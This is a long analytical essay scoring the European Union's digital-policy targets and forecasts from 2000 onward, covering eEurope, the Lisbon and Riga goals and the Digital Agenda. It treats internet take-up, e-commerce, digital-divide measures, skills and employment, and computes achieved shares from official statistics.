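The next plan aimed to put internet connections to use. According to the European Commission's *eEurope 2005 Action Plan* (2004), Europe would have "modern online public services" and "a dynamic e-business environment" by the end of 2005, based on widely available broadband. Neither "modern" nor "dynamic" has a threshold, so a scorer has to rely on measures such as the share of services that people could complete online. That share had reached 43% by October 2003 and ranged from 15% to 72% across countries.

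The official evaluation didn't attempt this kind of scoring. Two consultancies, Rambøll Management and Technopolis, worked on it from January 2006 to July 2007, and the Commission reported the results in its *Final Evaluation of the eEurope 2005 Action Plan* (2009). The evaluators asked whether the plan was relevant, whether its committees worked efficiently, and whether it had influenced national policy. They concluded that it had influenced policy, since some governments used it as a reference point and others as a reason to coordinate their ministries. It also helped to keep ICT on the political agenda when interest was fading. The evaluators called the usefulness of one of the plan's advisory groups "highly questionable".

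These findings may all be correct, but they concern how a European plan affected civil servants. A government could have rewritten its strategy because of eEurope 2005 without any more people filing their tax returns online. The Commission still took the evaluation as confirmation of the plan's "effectiveness".

In the same document, the Commission wrote that by the end of 2002 there was "little evidence" that getting Europe online had led to new jobs and services. Its 2003 report had put this more gently, saying that such benefits needed a long process of reorganisation and were beyond the scope of a two-year plan. That is a fair point about timing, but it also means that the 67% score for eEurope 2002 gives almost no information about whether the later promises in the chain came true.

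### The forecast of internet users

The targets measure delivery, so we need forecasts to judge how well anyone in Brussels could predict the spread of the internet. In a forecast published in February 2000, the European Commission estimated that there were about 50 million European internet users at the end of 1999 and expected that number to double by 2003.

That forecast was too low. By spring 2002 EITO, the industry body behind the Commission's shortage figures, counted 148 million web users, or 38% of the population, according to The Media Leader's *European Ecommerce Forecasts From eMarketer*. The number of users had risen by 98 million, compared with the forecast 50 million, so the achieved share was already 1.96 with more than a year left until the end of 2003.

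But the forecast's starting figure of 50 million users looks suspicious. In October 2000, 35% of women and 50% of men told the Commission's pollsters that they used the internet. EITO's numbers imply a population of about 390 million, and if four-fifths of them were over 15, there were some 130 million users by then. If both figures used the same definition, the number of users grew by a factor of 2.6 in ten months, while household connections grew by a factor of about 1.6 between March and October of that year. It is much more likely that the 50 million left out people whom the pollsters later counted, perhaps those who went online only at work or at school.

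Household connections are a better test because the Commission measured them the same way throughout. They had doubled by late 2001 and reached 2.3 times their original level by November 2002. If the number of users grew at the same rate, the achieved share is about 1.3 instead of 1.96. This is only an approximation, because it is based on households rather than people and the telephone survey missed homes without a fixed line. By either figure, the forecast came true early and was too cautious.

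A careless choice of data could make internet use appear to fall. In the Commission's November 2002 poll, 47% of women and 60% of men used the internet, which is a little over half of adults overall. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put the figure at 47% of individuals in 2004. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Eurostat ran a different survey and the Union had grown to 25 members by then.

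The market research firm Forrester estimated that 16 million Europeans started using the web in 1999, according to *Northern Europe Will Close The eCommerce Gap With The US*. A naive baseline that added the same number every year would have given 114 million users by the end of 2003, which is closer to the outcome than the Commission's 100 million. The Commission had predicted that growth would slow at once. But a baseline that assumed the number of users would keep doubling each year would have given 800 million, about twice the population.

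Two years later, the Commission made the opposite mistake and overestimated growth in household access. In February 2002, when 37.7% of households were connected, it wrote that an average of 50% and a minimum of 30% in every country "could be achieved" by the end of the year if the slower governments made more effort. All fifteen countries except Greece reached 30%, but the average was only 42.6% in November. It had risen by 4.9 of the 12.3 points the Commission had thought possible, an achieved share of 0.4.

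Nobody can check the condition about effort, but the Commission had the information to predict more accurately. It noted in the same report that take-up "may have reached a plateau", because most homes with a computer in the leading countries were already connected. Extending the pace of the previous half-year would have given about 41%, an error of less than two points. Its 50% figure is close to the result of extending the average pace since March 2000, which includes the boom that had already ended.

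### The forecast of online trade

The Commission forecast that e-commerce would grow from $17 billion in 1999 to about $360 billion in 2003. It correctly predicted growth, but how accurate its figures were depends on what counts as e-commerce. Forecasters didn't agree on that even for 1999, the year that had just ended. Forrester expected €36 billion for that year, more than twice the figure from the Commission's source at the exchange rate of the time.

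The forecast was not unusually bold. IDC predicted $430 billion for Western Europe by 2003, according to InternetNews' *Overseas E-Commerce to Equal Half of Global Spending By 2003*. An OECD chapter, *Growth of Electronic Commerce* (1999), forecast $1 trillion worldwide for 2003 to 2005 and described the estimates it had adopted as "very speculative" and among the highest available.

On the broadest count, trade was ahead of schedule. EITO estimated Western European internet commerce at about €172 billion in 2001, roughly $154 billion, while the Commission's chart showed $88 billion for that year. But if EITO counted as broadly as Forrester had in 1999, the equivalent figure on the narrower definition would be closer to $70 billion, and trade would be behind schedule. The outcome data also come from EITO, an industry body whose own forecasts were circulating in 2000, so they are not an independent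 check.

Low consumer sales are not a fair reason to fail the forecast, because the Commission had predicted that less than a tenth of the total, under $36 billion, would come from consumers. As a forecast of shopping alone, the total would have been wildly optimistic. The research firm eMarketer put online sales to European consumers at $16.5 billion in 2001, and even its very bullish projection for 2003 was only $82 billion. In its final report on eEurope 2002, the Commission estimated that consumers did around 1% of their retail spending online.

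The claim that businesses would account for over 90% is easier to test, and on an internet-only definition it was probably wrong. In 2003 the Commission put the business share at "more than two-thirds". Statistics Norway (2004) found that other enterprises accounted for 76% of Norwegian firms' internet turnover in 2003 and private consumers for 21%. Norway is not in the EU, but there is no obvious reason why its business share should have been much lower than its neighbours'.

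Yet the claim could be nearly right under a broader definition. Large companies had long exchanged orders directly between their computers, using a system called electronic data interchange (EDI). Alchempro's *EU e-commerce turnover up 17% in 2014* (2015) reports official EU figures showing that firms received 17% of their turnover from electronic sales that year, with 12 points coming through EDI-type messages and 5 through websites and apps. Only 2 of the 17 points were web sales to consumers. Businesses and public bodies accounted for 60% of web sales and, if they placed all the EDI orders, 88% of all electronic sales. Two honest scorers could also reach totals that differ by more than a factor of three, depending on whether they counted EDI. These figures are from eleven years after the forecast's deadline, so they can't settle whether it was right.

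Exchange rates are also a problem, because the Commission made its forecast in dollars and the euro gained about a quarter against the dollar between 2001 and 2003. That change alone would have raised the dollar value of €172 billion in trade from $154 billion to about $195 billion.

The total of $360 billion should therefore count as undetermined. On EITO's count, the forecast would beat a straight line through the figures for 1997 to 1999, which gave $48 billion, as long as trade grew at least slightly after 2001. It would also beat the $2.3 trillion that comes from repeating the growth rate of 1999. Forecasters correctly expected growth to be very fast but to slow down, a pattern that neither simple extrapolation captured.

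The Commission's own view in February 2002 was gloomier. It wrote that e-commerce was growing "much slower than expected" and that only 4% of internet users said they bought things online frequently. It also noted that nobody had predicted the enormous success of sites where private individuals sold things to each other, a development that no forecast of total online trade could have revealed.

### Why the access targets did well

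Governments did best on targets they could meet by spending money or passing a law. Results were weaker where more depended on other people's decisions: 93% of schools were connected, compared with 43% of households, and fewer than 10% of internet users had sent the government a form. In its questionnaire, the Spanish government credited the plan's progress partly to "realistic" targets in areas where the public sector could make a difference. This is a sensible way to write an action plan, but it means that a high score partly reflects the choice of easy targets.

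The deadlines were also short, with all the targets due within about two and a half years and many within a year. Officials often knew which laws were before the European Parliament and which networks were under construction, so they were describing work in progress as much as making predictions.

The internet was also spreading quickly before the eEurope plan existed. This made predictions that required only an increase easier to meet, but it also makes it hard to credit the plan with much of the rise. Between March and October 2000, the share of households online grew by about 1.4 percentage points a month. At that pace, nearly 65% of homes would have been online by November 2002. The actual figure was 42.6%, so growth was slower for most of the plan's life than at its start. That doesn't show that the plan failed, since growth tends to slow once the keenest households are online, and it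 might have slowed more without cheaper access. But the figures show no acceleration that could be attributed to eEurope.

Norwegian businesses provide a rough comparison. Norway was outside the Union and had no part in agreeing the 64 targets, though it joined the Commission's benchmarking and had a national plan modelled on eEurope. According to Statistics Norway, the share of Norwegian businesses with internet access rose from 40% in 1998 to 87% in early 2003. Eurostat found that 89% of EU enterprises used the internet in 2004. The shares were nearly the same, and most firms in both places probably connected because their customers and suppliers were doing so.

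## Scoring the promises of digital inclusion and basic skills

By November 2002 more than four in ten EU households were online, but that share could have risen without any poor or elderly households getting a connection. eEurope 2002 and its successors combined three forecasts that need separate scores: more people would go online, the gaps between groups would close, and internet access would reduce social exclusion.

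Each claim can come true without the next. If every group gains ten percentage points, use rises but the gaps stay the same. If the gaps close, new users may still be as poor and isolated as before.

### Who was online at the start

In its jobs paper of February 2000, the European Commission called the European information society "still largely exclusive". In 1998, 37% of people with high incomes used the internet, compared with 19% of those with medium incomes and 13% of those with low incomes. At the end of that year, women made up only a quarter of users in Europe, but about half in the United States.

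The income figures are hard to compare with later ones, because they came from IDC and the Commission didn't give the cutoffs between income groups. *Benchmarking in a Policy Perspective*, a 2006 report on measuring digital divides, puts internet use among the poorest quarter of people surveyed in 2002 at 12%. The apparent fall from 13% is probably due only to the two surveys using different cutoffs.

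The European Commission's poll figures for men and women are easier to compare. Between October 2000 and November 2002, internet use rose from 50% to 60% among men and from 35% to 47% among women. The Commission concluded that the difference had "reduced only marginally". That is true on one of three measures, the gap in percentage points, which fell from 15 to 13.

| Measure | October 2000 | November 2002 | Result |
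|---|---|---|---|
| Men's rate minus women's rate | 15 points | 13 points | Barely narrower |
| Women's rate divided by men's rate | 0.70 | 0.78 | Clearly narrower |
| Women's share offline divided by men's share offline | 1.30 | 1.33 | Slightly wider |

All three rows are based on the same four numbers. Women's use grew by a third and men's by a fifth, so the ratio of women's use to men's improved. But the share of men offline fell by a fifth and the share of women offline fell slightly less, so women became slightly more over-represented among people still offline.

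### Choosing a measure of the gap

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then rapidly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. *Benchmarking in a Policy Perspective* uses simulated curves to show how this affects measures of inequality. In the simplest case, two groups follow the same curve, one 28 months behind the other. After two years, 6% of the leading group and 1% of the lagging group are online. After six years the shares are 53% and 18%, and after ten years 95% and 80%. The gap therefore grows from 5 percentage points to 35 and then shrinks to 15, although the lag remains 28 months throughout.

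The report recommends dividing the disadvantaged group's rate by the population average. This ratio equals 1 when the group has caught up, and it is closer to 1 for two groups near the ceiling than for two groups halfway there. The report rejects comparisons of growth rates, which the 2002 American report *A Nation Online* had used to argue that the divide was closing. In another of the simulations, the disadvantaged group never catches up, yet from about the fifth year its rate grows faster than the leaders' rate.

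The ratio has its own weakness, because it has to rise once nearly everyone is online. If 90% of a country uses the internet, at least 60% of any group that makes up a quarter of the population must be online, even if everyone offline belongs to that group. In the simulation with the 28-month delay, members of the lagging group are about as likely as the leaders to be offline after two years, but four times as likely after ten. A scorer should therefore publish the group's actual rate next to the ratio.

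Gaps in computer and internet use did not close during the eEurope 2002 period, even when measured as a ratio. *Benchmarking in a Policy Perspective* describes an index that compares use in four groups (women, people aged 50 or over, people who left school by 15, and the poorest quarter) with the population average. The index was about 53 out of 100 in both 1997 and 2002, so use in these groups grew only as fast as the average. Differences between countries were also growing. Disadvantaged groups reached 65% of the average in Sweden, but only 27% in Portugal, where the figure was falling.

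### The Riga targets

In June 2006, ministers from 34 countries met in Riga and set targets for narrowing gaps in internet use, according to CORDIS's *European ministers set targets for eInclusion*. The *Ministerial Declaration* (2006) reports that internet use in Europe in 2005 was 68% among people aged 16 to 24 and 10% among those over 65. It was 73% among highly educated people and 24% among those with little education. The ministers' target for 2010 was to halve the gap between average use and use by older people, people with disabilities, women, people with little education, the unemployed and residents of less-developed regions.

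The promise to halve the gap did not include a way to measure it. The European Commission's *Measuring progress in e-Inclusion* (2007) compared rates of regular use (at least once a week) as a ratio and averaged the results for seven groups. It also projected each group's use to 2010 by fitting an S-curve to the data for 2003 to 2006, assuming that every group would eventually reach 100%. It concluded that progress was running at half the necessary speed and that the gap would halve only around 2015.

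| Group | Ratio to average, 2005 | Needed in 2010 to halve the gap | Projected in 2007 for 2010 | Actual, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Aged 55–64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Low education | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Economically inactive | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Aged 65–74 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The last column comes from the European Commission's 2009 review of i2010 and covers 27 countries, whereas the 2005 ratios and the projections cover only the 15 older member states. This difference explains part of the disappointing result for people aged 55 to 64, the one group that officials had expected to come close to the target. Women had already met the target, which officials had expected them to miss narrowly.

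The overall projection held up well. The average ratio for the 27 countries was 0.60 in 2005, so halving the gap meant reaching 0.80. The European Commission's *Europe's Digital Competitiveness Report* (2010) gives a ratio of 0.68 for 2009. The achieved share was therefore 0.4 with four-fifths of the time gone, exactly half the pace needed. The Commission had endorsed the target and, a year later, correctly projected that it would be missed.

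The gap widened in percentage points, from roughly 17 to 19. Average regular use rose from 43% to 60% between 2005 and 2009, while the ratios imply that average use across the seven groups rose from about 26% to 41%. If "differences" in the declaration means differences in percentage points, Europe moved away from its target. That reading is closer to the declaration's wording, but the ratio is the fairer measure here because most groups were then on the steep part of the adoption curve, where a gap in points tends to grow whatever governments do.

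Changes in who belonged to a group also affected the score. The ratio for unemployed people rose by 0.07 in 2009. The Commission thought this was partly because the recession had increased unemployment, which would have added people who were already online to the group. Meanwhile, the ratio for people on low incomes fell by 0.06, to 0.56, because their use rose only slightly while everyone else's rose faster. This fall did not affect the score because the ministers had left income out of the Riga targets, even though it was one of the first gaps the Commission had reported.

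Nobody can score the target for people with disabilities, because the EU's surveys did not identify them. The nearest evidence is on public websites, all of which the ministers wanted to meet minimum accessibility standards by 2010. In 2005, 3% of those tested met the standards. In 2007 the figure was 5%, an achieved share of 0.02. A follow-up study in 2008 found that 2.9% of websites of all kinds passed manual testing, and government sites did somewhat better.

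The ministers did meet their much easier target of extending broadband coverage to at least 90% of the population by 2010. Coverage was already 87% in 2005 and reached 94% in 2009. But at the end of 2006, only 71% of rural residents could get a connection, compared with 89% of the population nationally.

### How late the gaps closed

The closest figures for 2010 come from the European Commission (2011), which reported regular use of 65% in the population and 48% in disadvantaged groups. That is a ratio of 0.74, so the Riga target had still not been met in its final year.

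The EU's next programme, the Digital Agenda, aimed for 75% regular internet use by 2015. The European Commission's *Digital Agenda Scoreboard 2014* (2014) put the share at 72%. Use among unemployed people, older people and those with little education had risen from 41% to 57% since the start of the decade, according to BIDD's *The EU 2014 Digital Scoreboard* (2014), a repost of the Commission's announcement. This time both measures showed the gap between these groups and the whole population narrowing, with the difference down from 19 points to 15 and the ratio up from 0.68 to 0.79.

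If that ratio is comparable with the Riga index, Europe had almost halved the gap about four years late, close to the date officials had projected in 2007. The comparison is rough because this series leaves out women and rural residents, who were already near the average and would probably have raised the ratio.

The first claim did better. The European Commission's *Digital Agenda Scoreboard 2015* (2015) put regular internet use at "just below 75%". The Commission counted this as "reaching the target", although it was a fraction of a point short. Age and education had been the widest divides in 2005, and both were still wide ten years later. About half of elderly and less-educated people did not use the internet regularly, according to EPRS (2015), the European Parliament's research service.

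### Basic skills for teachers, workers and everyone else

The target was for all teachers to be "verifiably competent" in information society skills by the end of 2002, but the Commission's surveys measured only training. In 2002, just over half of EU teachers had received official training in using computers, and four in ten in using the internet. More than nine in ten used a computer at home, so many of those without training may still have been competent. The target failed because it required verification, and nobody had verified their competence.

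The goal was to give every worker the opportunity to become literate in these skills by the end of 2003. The share of the working population receiving computer training rose from 23% in 2000 to 29% in 2001 and then stopped rising. In every member state, far more people used computers at work than had been trained to. These figures don't show whether the goal was met, because a worker who turned down a course still had the opportunity. Aphaia's *15 million Europeans online for the first time in 2011* (2012) repeats a Commission finding that, a decade later, half of the EU's labour force still lacked sufficient ICT skills, though this result too depends on what counts as sufficient.

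At Riga the ministers had also promised to halve the gaps in digital literacy by 2010. They left the choice of indicator for later, and then the survey questions changed. On comparable questions, the average ratio for disadvantaged groups rose from 0.64 in 2006 to 0.68 in 2007. The 2005 ratio was 0.69, but it was based on different questions, so the apparent fall between 2005 and 2007 is unreliable. The 2009 ratio was 0.73, calculated from computer skills only. Halving the 2006 gap would have required a ratio of 0.82, so the ministers probably missed the target, but we can't score it exactly without a usable figure for 2005.

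The pass mark matters even more than the baseline. In 2009, 64% of Europeans had some digital skills, meaning they had done at least one task from a list that included moving a file and using a formula in a spreadsheet. Only 50% had done three or more, and 25% had done five or more. In disadvantaged groups the shares were 45%, 32% and 13%. The ratio of the disadvantaged share to the average was therefore 0.70 at the easiest standard and 0.52 at the hardest, so a government could report a smaller gap by choosing an easier standard.

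The European Union now aims for at least 80% of people aged 16 to 74 to have basic digital skills by 2030. In Eurostat's 2023 survey, about 56% did. The newer test is harder than the one behind the 2009 figure of 64%, so the lower result does not necessarily mean that skills declined. It covers five areas, including online safety and problem solving, and a person has to show some ability in each. The target remains open, but getting from 56% to 80% in seven years would take almost three and a half points a year. That is more than twice the pace between 2007 and 2009, when the share of people with any digital skills rose by one and a half points a year.

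### From access to skill

Researchers had expected the digital divide to change form. *Benchmarking in a Policy Perspective* summarises an account by the researcher Molnar, in which the divide first separates people with access from people without it, then users from non-users, and finally users from other users, according to what they can do online. This last divide is usually called the second-level digital divide.

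Hüsing and Selhofer did an early test using a survey of 28 European regions in which 51% of people used the internet. People with little education used it at 26% of the average rate and bought things online at 14% of the average rate. Much of the gap in shopping exists because people who are offline can't shop online. Dividing 14 by 26 shows that, among people already online, those with little education were about half as likely as the average user to buy anything there.

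The same calculation gives a different result for older people. They used the internet at 51% of the average rate and shopped online at 53%, so older users were about as likely to shop online as the average user. Their disadvantage in shopping arose entirely because fewer of them were online. But older users were only a third as likely to post in forums and chat rooms. The second-level divide was therefore real, but it varied by activity and group.

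Figures for 2007 in the Commission's review of i2010, which cover only internet users, confirm the pattern for education. Among users with little education, 35% looked up health information, 31% banked online and 33% used online government services. Among highly educated users, the shares were 47%, 56% and 62%. The gap was smallest for looking up health information and larger for the services that could save people money or a trip to an office.

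None of this proves that the internet caused the inequality, since educated people also had more money to manage and probably more dealings with officials. Tests of what people can do are better evidence of skill. The Commission's 2010 report describes tests in which most people could operate the technology but did far worse than expected at finding and evaluating information and using it for a purpose. This was true even of young people, whom policymakers often assumed to be skilled because they had grown up online.

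### Whether being online reduced exclusion

The third claim has the weakest evidence. For its review of i2010, the Commission drew on a study of a 2008 opinion survey. About 48% of internet users said they took part in social organisations such as sports clubs and voluntary groups, compared with 34% of people with no internet access. Users were also more likely to report a high level of trust in other people (36% compared with 28%).

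The survey included a third group, people who had internet access but did not use it. Of these, 33% took part in social organisations and 28% were highly trusting, almost exactly the same as people without access, so access alone evidently made no difference. Either using the internet helped people take part in society, or people who already took part chose to use it.

The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because it questioned each person only once. The Commission acknowledged this, and noted that testing for cause would require data on the same people before and after they went online, which did not exist. It thought the influence probably ran in both directions, with well-connected people gaining more from the internet and isolated people having less reason to use it. If that is right, the spread of the internet could help many people and still leave the most excluded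 further behind.

Being offline does not always mean missing out, however. In a survey of ten EU countries, 42% of people who used online government services also used them on behalf of family or friends, helping 2.6 people on average. In 2008, 38% of households without a connection said they did not need one, which was the most common reason given. Some of them were right, though others may not have known how a connection could help them. Counting every offline household as excluded would overstate the problem, but a quarter cited the cost of equipment and nearly as many a lack of skills.

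A defender of the programmes could reply that near-universal access was itself the promised result, and that critics find a new divide whenever an old one closes. Neelie Kroes, the commissioner responsible for the Digital Agenda, came close to this view in 2014 when she said "We have solved the internet access problem", though she added that the skills gap persisted. The reply has some merit, because it would be unfair to mark down a forecast from 2000 for missing a standard that did not exist until 2007.

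But the Commission's paper included competent teachers and computer-literate workers from the beginning, and the ministers at Riga chose to set targets for the gaps. Access also took longer than the reply implies. EUbusiness reported that one in four Europeans had still never used the internet when the Commission published its 2012 scoreboard, two years after the Lisbon Strategy ended. The reply is a good defence of the promise that more people would go online, if one allows extra time, but it does not defend the promise that the gaps would close on schedule. The verdict on social exclusion has to be undetermined.

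## Scoring the promises of jobs

At Lisbon in March 2000, EU leaders set out to raise the employment rate from 61% to as close as possible to 70% by 2010. Ten years later, the European Commission reported in its evaluation of the strategy that the rate had risen from 62% in 2000 to 66% in 2008, before the financial crisis pushed it down. At the 2008 peak, Europe had covered 4 of the 8 percentage points between 62% and the 70% target, an achieved share of 0.5.

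It is much harder to establish how much of that rise the information society caused. Politicians rarely separated the effect of computers from that of the rest of the Lisbon programme, and the consultants who forecast jobs in particular industries seldom agreed on what those industries included.

### The 70% target

The Commission's two percentages cover the 27 countries that belonged to the Union by 2007, but the leaders who set the target governed only 15 of them. The European Commission's *Labour market indicators* gives yearly rates for the 27, and the Commission published the same table for the 15. The leaders also wanted more than 60% of women in work and, from 2001, half of people aged 55 to 64.

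| Group | Countries | 2000 | 2008 | 2009 | Target for 2010 | Achieved share, 2008 | Achieved share, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 15–64 | 27 | 62.2% | 65.9% | 64.6% | 70% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Everyone aged 15–64 | 15 | 63.4% | 67.3% | 65.9% | 70% | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Women aged 15–64 | 27 | 53.7% | 59.1% | 58.6% | 60% | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Women aged 15–64 | 15 | 54.1% | 60.4% | 59.9% | 60% | 1.07 | 0.98 |
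| People aged 55–64 | 27 | 36.9% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 50% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| People aged 55–64 | 15 | 37.8% | 47.4% | 48.0% | 50% | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The original 15 countries met the employment target for women in 2008 and fell just below it in 2009. The employment rate of older workers rose the most and kept rising through the crisis. Men held down the overall rate, because their employment rate in these countries was lower in 2009 (71.9%) than in 2000 (72.8%).

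The overall rate probably fell further in 2010, the target year. Agence Europe, citing Eurostat's survey, reported that the rate among people aged 20 to 64 in the 27 countries fell from 69.1% in 2009 to 68.6% in 2010. If the rate for ages 15 to 64 also fell by half a percentage point, it ended at about 64.1%, an achieved share of 0.24. The same fall would have left the original 15 countries at about 65.4%, a share of 0.30.

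These results look better when measured from the leaders' own starting point of 61%. The later tables show a higher employment rate for the 15 countries, 62.5% in 1999 and 63.4% in 2000, partly because employment was growing quickly and probably also because statisticians revised the series. Measured from 61%, the share of the targeted increase achieved by 2008 would be 0.70 instead of 0.59, but some of that progress came before the summit or only from revised statistics.

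The age range matters even more. The Europe 2020 strategy aimed for 75% employment among people aged 20 to 64, a range that leaves out teenagers, most of whom are at school. Employment in that range reached 70.0% across the 27 countries in 2007, three years before the Lisbon deadline. It fell below 70% in 2009 and returned to that level only in 2015, at 70.1%, according to EUbusiness' *70 pct employment for 20-64 yr-olds in EU* (2016). The rate for ages 15 to 64, the range used at Lisbon, ran about four and a half points lower in the years when both rates are available, so it was probably still around 65.5% in 2015. On that measure, Europe was well short of its target five years after the deadline.

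Governments could reasonably blame the crisis for part of the miss, since nobody at Lisbon had promised 70% during a deep recession, but they were already behind before it. Between 2005 and 2008, a good period, the rate in the original 15 rose by about 0.6 points a year. Two more years at that pace would have brought it to 68.6%, an achieved share of 0.78, and the 27 would have reached about 67.5%. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, likewise wrote that the Union had been far from many Lisbon targets before the crisis and that the recession merely made the 2010 date unrealistic.

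The leaders as a group set 70% only as a target, but Tony Blair, the British prime minister, came closer to forecasting it. According to Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament, Blair told MPs three days after the summit that its measures should help to bring the rate to "something close to 70 per cent", and added, "I have no doubt that that is achievable." Scored as a forecast for the 15 countries, 70% was 4.1 points too high in 2009. Assuming that the rate would stay at its 2000 level would have given a figure 2.5 points too low. The gain over that baseline is 1 − 4.1/2.5, or −0.64, so the assumption of no change did better. In 2008 the 70% forecast did better, with a gain of 0.31.

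### Twenty million jobs

People also remember Lisbon for a promise of 20 million jobs, a number that came from the British delegation's account of the summit. The Irish Times' *All lay claim to success at dot.com summit* reported that the British said the summit would create at least that many in the next decade. European Sources Online's *European Council, Lisbon, 22-23 March 2000* (2000), compiled two days after the summit ended, reported that Blair "suggested that the dot.com economy might create 20 million jobs". Agence Europe's *For Antonio Guterres, "Lisbon Strategy" and recognised role of the European Council* (2000) reported that Blair called a target of 200 million realistic, which must be a slip, because only 167 million people in the 15 countries had jobs.

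One of these claims attributes the jobs to the whole summit programme and the other to the internet economy, and "would create at least" is much stronger than "might create". Blair's opening statement to Parliament gave the employment rate but no total number of jobs. Eurofound's *Intermediate employment targets agreed at Stockholm* lists only the overall rate and the women's rate as the main employment goals from Lisbon.

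The 20 million figure probably came from the target of raising the employment rate from 61% to 70%. The 15 countries had 248.6 million people aged 15 to 64 in 2000, so a rise of nine percentage points would put 22.4 million more people in work. The target was to get "as close as possible" to 70%, which could explain rounding down to 20 million. If the figure did come from the target, it was not an estimate of how many jobs the internet would create.

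Total employment in the 15 countries rose by 14.1 million between 2000 and 2008, an achieved share of 0.71. By 2009 the increase since 2000 had fallen to 10.8 million, or 0.54. Both scores are higher than those for the employment rate because the population grew. If the employment rate for people aged 15 to 64 had stayed at its 2000 level, 6.4 million more of them would still have been in work in 2008. Employment in that age group actually rose by 16.4 million, so the higher rate accounts for about 10 million of the increase.

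In its evaluation, the Commission counted 18 million new jobs before the crisis. That figure covers 27 countries, so it doesn't show that the 15 whose leaders made the promise at Lisbon had nearly kept it. The total also depends on which data series is used. In the Commission's table for the 27, total employment rose by 16.6 million between 2000 and 2008, while the number of workers aged 15 to 64 rose by 18.9 million. Total employment then fell by 4.1 million in 2009.

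Politicians used such numbers both before and after Lisbon. European Sources Online notes that a 1993 Commission white paper aimed for 15 million new jobs by 2000. When the Commission relaunched the strategy in 2005, it promised that full implementation would raise GDP by at least 3% by 2010 and so create some six million jobs, according to CORDIS's *Commission fires the starting gun in Europe's race for growth and jobs*. Employment in the 27 countries was already 7.5 million above its 2005 level in 2007, but only 5.5 million above it in 2009.

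Neither number shows whether the 2005 promise came true. The Commission meant six million more jobs than Europe would have had without the reforms, and no employment series contains that comparison. The promise also depended on governments carrying out every part of the strategy, and the Commission later said they had not.

### What raised employment

The timing of the job gains makes it hard to credit the internet for them. Household internet connections more than doubled between March 2000 and November 2002, but the employment rate in the 15 countries rose by only 0.7 points in 2001 and 0.1 in 2002. In March 2003, Agence Europe reported a gain of five million jobs since the start of the Lisbon strategy, of which just 500,000 came in 2002. Employment picked up again when the wider economy did, and the rate rose by 0.8 points in 2006. The internet could have had a delayed effect, since firms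 take years to reorganise, but an ordinary economic upswing would have produced the same pattern.

The Commission argued that the upswing could not explain everything. It said that unemployment fell by 28% between 2005 and 2008, that wages did not surge as they usually do in a boom, and that employment had risen for too long to be only cyclical. The argument about wages is the most persuasive. The fall in unemployment is weak evidence because booms reduce unemployment anyway. The Commission's annual table also shows a fall of only 19%, from 20.8 million people to 16.8 million. The Commission was arguing for labour market reform and wage restraint, and it did not mention computers among the causes.

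*Lisbon post 2010* (2009), a paper from the CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau, found that women and older workers accounted for most of the increase in employment across the 27 countries. In the original 15, women accounted for 10.7 million of the 16.4 million extra workers. Many of them had previously been outside the labour force. According to Eurostat figures reported in Agence Europe's *Participation in labour market* (2010), the share of women neither working nor looking for work fell from 39.9% in 2000 to 35.7% in 2009, while the share of men fell only from 22.8% to 22.2%.

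In 2000 the European Council had named both groups as the weak point of European employment, so it had correctly identified where new workers could come from. But people aged 55 to 64, whose employment rate rose the most, were among the least likely to be online. In 2005 the share of them who used the internet regularly was about two-thirds of the average. Later retirement is a more likely explanation for the rise than the internet, especially because their employment rate kept rising after 2008, when nearly everyone else's fell.

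National results don't suggest a strong link with the internet either. Irish households were about four times as likely as Greek ones to have an internet connection in late 2002. But according to the European Commission's *Employment rates in EU Member States in 2009 and progress towards Lisbon*, Ireland's employment rate in 2009 was 3.3 points below its 2000 level, while Greece's was 4.8 points above. Ireland's rate had fallen 5.7 points in a single year. The crisis explains most of that fall, and two countries can't show what happened in the other 25. Still, if internet access had been a major cause of employment, the much better connected country would probably not have had the worse result.

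A rough calculation suggests that the ICT and media industries could have directly supplied at most about 28% of the new jobs. Selhofer's 2000 review, *Skills Shortage vs. Job Creation*, found that most studies put these industries at 4 to 7% of the workforce. In the 15 countries, that would be between 6.7 and 11.7 million people. If that number grew by a third between 2000 and 2008, the industries would have added 2.2 to 3.9 million jobs, or 16 to 28% of the total increase. Growth of a third is a generous assumption, since an official German count shows growth of only about 2% a year in the late 1990s.

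That is close to the Commission's 1998 claim that the information society was creating one in four net new jobs. The earlier claim is less impressive than it sounds, because any growing industry supplies a large share of new jobs when few others are growing. The Commission had counted 300,000 new jobs in ICT and media over two years in which the whole economy added about 1.2 million. The same annual gain of 150,000 would have been only 4% of the 3.6 million jobs that the 15 countries added in 2000.

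The industries could also have created work elsewhere. Selhofer reports an estimate by FAIR, a research project under an EU programme, that every direct job in e-commerce led to about three more among suppliers and in shops where the new workers spent their wages. The project estimated a total of 172,724 jobs in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom in 1998, of which 41,621 were direct. Even with the indirect jobs included, this was about 0.1% of employment in the 15 countries. The number of jobs might have grown many times over by 2008, but an estimate of the net effect would also have to account for the shops, travel agencies and bank branches that had closed.

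The leaders had asked for better jobs as well as more of them. Part-time work rose from 17.7% of employment in the 15 countries in 2000 to 21.0% in 2008. The employment rate rose by 3.9 points, but by only 2.7 points when jobs are converted into full-time equivalents, so the amount of work grew more slowly than the number of workers. This is not necessarily bad news, because many people prefer part-time work.

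The European Council's claim that a job is the best safeguard against exclusion also had a mixed result. The Commission conceded in 2010 that the new jobs had not sufficiently reached the people furthest from the labour market, and that those jobs had not always lifted people out of poverty. EAPN (2010), a European network of anti-poverty organisations, rejected the Commission's generally favourable verdict on the strategy. It asked why anyone should expect growth and jobs, which had failed to reduce poverty in good years, to help 79 million poor people in a crisis.

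### Forecasts for particular industries

The consulting firm Booz, Allen & Hamilton made one of the most detailed forecasts of the period, for the German economics ministry. It expected employment in IT and multimedia to grow from 706,000 in 1997 to 1,069,000 in 2002, a rise of 51%. Public debate focused on a rounded figure, "350,000 additional jobs". According to Selhofer, the firm said only that these jobs could appear if Germany made significant progress in training IT professionals, helping new businesses and encouraging the use of new telecommunications. The forecast was therefore conditional, with no threshold for "significant progress".

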